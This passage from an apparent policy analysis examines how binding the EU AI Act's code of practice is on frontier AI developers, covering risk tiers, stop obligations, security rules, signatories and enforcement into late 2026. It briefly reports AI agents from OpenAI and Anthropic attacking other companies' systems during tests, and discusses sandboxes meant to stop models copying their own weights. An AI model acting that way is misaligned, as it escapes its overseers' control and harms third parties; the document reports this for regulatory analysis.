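The company then adds a safety margin to allow for abilities the testers missed, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users get around. With this margin, it treats the model as tier 3. The current safeguards are good enough only for tier 2, so the company cannot go ahead. It restricts the advanced hacking functions to vetted users, adds monitoring and repeats the assessment. If the remaining risk meets its criteria, it may release the model.

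By 30 June, the company must send the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The report includes the relevant test results, at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send a shorter version by 30 June and the full report by 21 July, 15 business days later. The company does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

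While the model is among the company's most capable, the company generally has to update the report every six months, and sooner if something undermines the report's reasoning. If the company learns that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it has five days to file an initial incident report, or two if the breach seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Both incident deadlines are much shorter than SB 53's normal one.

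### Does the code oblige a company to stop?

Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), comparing the code with company frameworks, calls this a go/no-go decision. A company must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, and it may have to withdraw a model already in use.

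On paper, this goes further than Anthropic's current policy, under which any required delay depends on where competitors stand. It also covers more than OpenAI's promise to halt at its Critical thresholds, because it applies to every systemic risk, including manipulation.

The obligation is weakest during development. A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but it can rely on the quick tests until then, because no fixed point in training requires a full assessment. A research prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack might never get one.

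The company also decides what level of risk is acceptable. It has to justify its criteria, but the chapter sets no maximum probability of a catastrophe and lists no capabilities that are always too dangerous. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore both comply even if one refuses to release anything at tier 3 and the other releases its model because it considers monitoring sufficient.

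The AI Office can object to a company's criteria because the chapter requires them to be "appropriate", which its glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. It could easily challenge limits set so high that no model would ever reach them, but companies are more likely to choose lenient but defensible limits, which would be much harder to challenge.

### Can competitors' conduct excuse weaker safeguards?

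The chapter requires a signatory to show that the risks from its own model are acceptable, whatever its competitors do. It has no escape clause like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

Competitors' models could still influence that judgement. The information companies gather about a risk may include the capabilities of other models on the market, and the text does not expressly forbid companies from arguing that their own model adds little to the existing risk. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept criteria based only on marginal risk.

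A company is exempt from the chapter's security rules for a model if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal the weaker model. So if one developer published the weights of a very strong model, developers of weaker models could stop guarding their weights without breaking the code. The rules on safeguards against misuse would still apply.

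Competitors can also raise the standard, because many of the chapter's requirements refer to the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. If one company shows that a better test or filter works, the others may have to adopt something as good. METR (2025) published a model text to help companies turn the code into a framework, showing which requirement each part comes from.

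### Minimum security requirements

The chapter leaves companies less freedom on security, because it specifies some of the attackers they must plan for. These attackers include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. They also include insiders, a term that covers senior researchers and the AI models themselves. State-backed thieves are not on the minimum list, but a company must plan for them if it expects them to target it.

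Two months before the code appeared, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 standard covers. The chapter requires companies to protect against insiders but does not specify how skilled an insider they must be able to stop, so Anthropic may be able to comply without changing that standard.

The chapter also calls for "sandboxes around models", meaning isolated environments that the models cannot leave. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the chapter by August 2025, about a year before they disclosed the break-ins by their models. Because of the sandbox provision, the code came closer to covering those failures than either company's own framework. However, the stated purpose of the sandboxes is to stop a model from copying its own weights, and a company may use other measures that achieve this. OpenAI or Anthropic could argue that an attack on someone else's website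 is a different problem.

### Changing the framework

A signatory that changes its framework must record what it changed and why, and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days. The new version must still be at least state of the art, and the company must still be able to show that its models' risks are acceptable. A company could therefore break the rules simply by weakening its framework, which is not the case under SB 53.

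At least once a year after releasing a model, the company must also review whether its framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it, and record any failures and the reasons for them. A serious incident or near miss can require an earlier review. These reviews may reveal lapses like Anthropic's missing biological filters, but the company conducts them itself and may miss some failures.

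The public sees less of this material than the AI Office does. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. California requires large developers to publish the framework itself, with limited redactions.

### How the drafts changed

The drafters gave companies more freedom in the third draft, which the AI Office issued on 11 March 2025. According to the legal information service Lexis+, they removed key performance indicators and asked companies to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. The final text kept that approach. The AI Office might have used the indicators as a common measure to compare companies, but it now has to assess each company's argument separately.

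The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its revisions mainly as streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. The drafters also sharpened the reporting requirements, so the changes did not all favour the companies. The third draft had 16 commitments on systemic risk and the final version has ten, but the drop shows little about strictness because one commitment can contain many requirements. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that the drafters "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk. The drafters finished the code about ten weeks after the planned date of 2 May.

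It is hard to establish who caused particular changes. The drafters invited comments through a survey and promised to improve the text in response to stakeholders in general. Meta had complained that the Commission's work in this area stifled innovation. The extra freedom in the third draft is consistent with that complaint but does not show that Meta caused the change, and the final version did not satisfy the company.

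### Who signed, and what refusal changes

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. In September 2026, the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright rules. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu are not on the list.

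Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The US administration also criticised the code, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

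A company that refuses to sign the code is still subject to the Act. It loses the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), and has to convince the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. According to Bertuzzi's article, observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

By refusing to sign the code, Meta exposed itself to more scrutiny but also avoided explicitly promising to stop when risks are unacceptable. If the Commission wanted Meta to hold back a model, it would have to rely on the Act's general duty to mitigate systemic risk, and Meta could dispute what that duty requires.

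### Enforcement since August 2026

In March 2026, before the AI Office's powers took effect, an official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information with it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The office is also fairly small for the job. Pisonero Hernández reports that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. A Commission spokesman confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received a request, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame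 des informations*.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, later said that the Commission had sent safety questions to about ten developers of the most advanced models and copyright questions to about 20 companies, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Companies can face fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which suggests that the Commission is also checking companies that did not sign the code.

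The AI Office has also begun to explain what some of the code's general wording requires. It sent companies guidance on outside evaluation with its requests, and the European Commission has been consulting experts on how qualified and independent evaluators should be. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis, with a detailed checklist, of the commitment to decide who in a company is responsible for risk. One way to meet that commitment is to have an executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or product development. If the AI Office holds companies to such guidance, they will have less freedom to interpret the code.

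On 17 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reaches. The Act may be hard to apply here because the attacks happened during tests, and its duties are easiest to apply to models on the market.

The word "investigating" probably overstated what the AI Office was doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in November Virkkunen still described investigations as something the Commission could start later. She said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on 6 November, about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned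 of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A five-day deadline cannot help with that, because it starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its first one.

Virkkunen also told dpa that companies should not put systems they call very dangerous on the market. The code is more permissive. It allows the release of a model with dangerous capabilities if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI relied on similar reasoning when it released Astra.

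*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaign groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement in late November. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or opened formal proceedings under these rules. It has therefore not yet shown whether it would reject a company's definition of acceptable risk. Such a rejection would be the strongest evidence that the code binds companies to a standard other than their own.

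### Company frameworks, SB 53 and the code compared

The table applies the four senses of "binding" to each. The entries for the code apply to signatories of its safety chapter.

| What could bind the company | Company frameworks | SB 53 | EU code, backed by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal procedures | Can make safeguards a condition of launch, as with ASL-3, but the company designs the procedures | Company must describe its governance and give staff an anonymous way to report problems | Company must assign responsibility for risks, provide resources and review its own compliance at least yearly |
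| Consequences of breaking a public promise | Criticism, resignations and lost trust, which a company can reduce by revising the promise first | Company must publish its framework and explain changes, so outsiders can see more of what it promised | AI Office sees unredacted documents, but the public may get only summaries |
| A law requiring the company to follow its own policy | None, unless a law covers the document | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the company may weaken the policy | Indirectly: signatories agree to carry out their frameworks, and breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
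| A law requiring the company to meet someone else's standard | None | Very little: it must publish and report certain information, but no particular safeguard is compulsory | Partly: the code specifies risks to assess, attackers to plan for, outside testing and a duty not to proceed, but the company defines acceptable risk |
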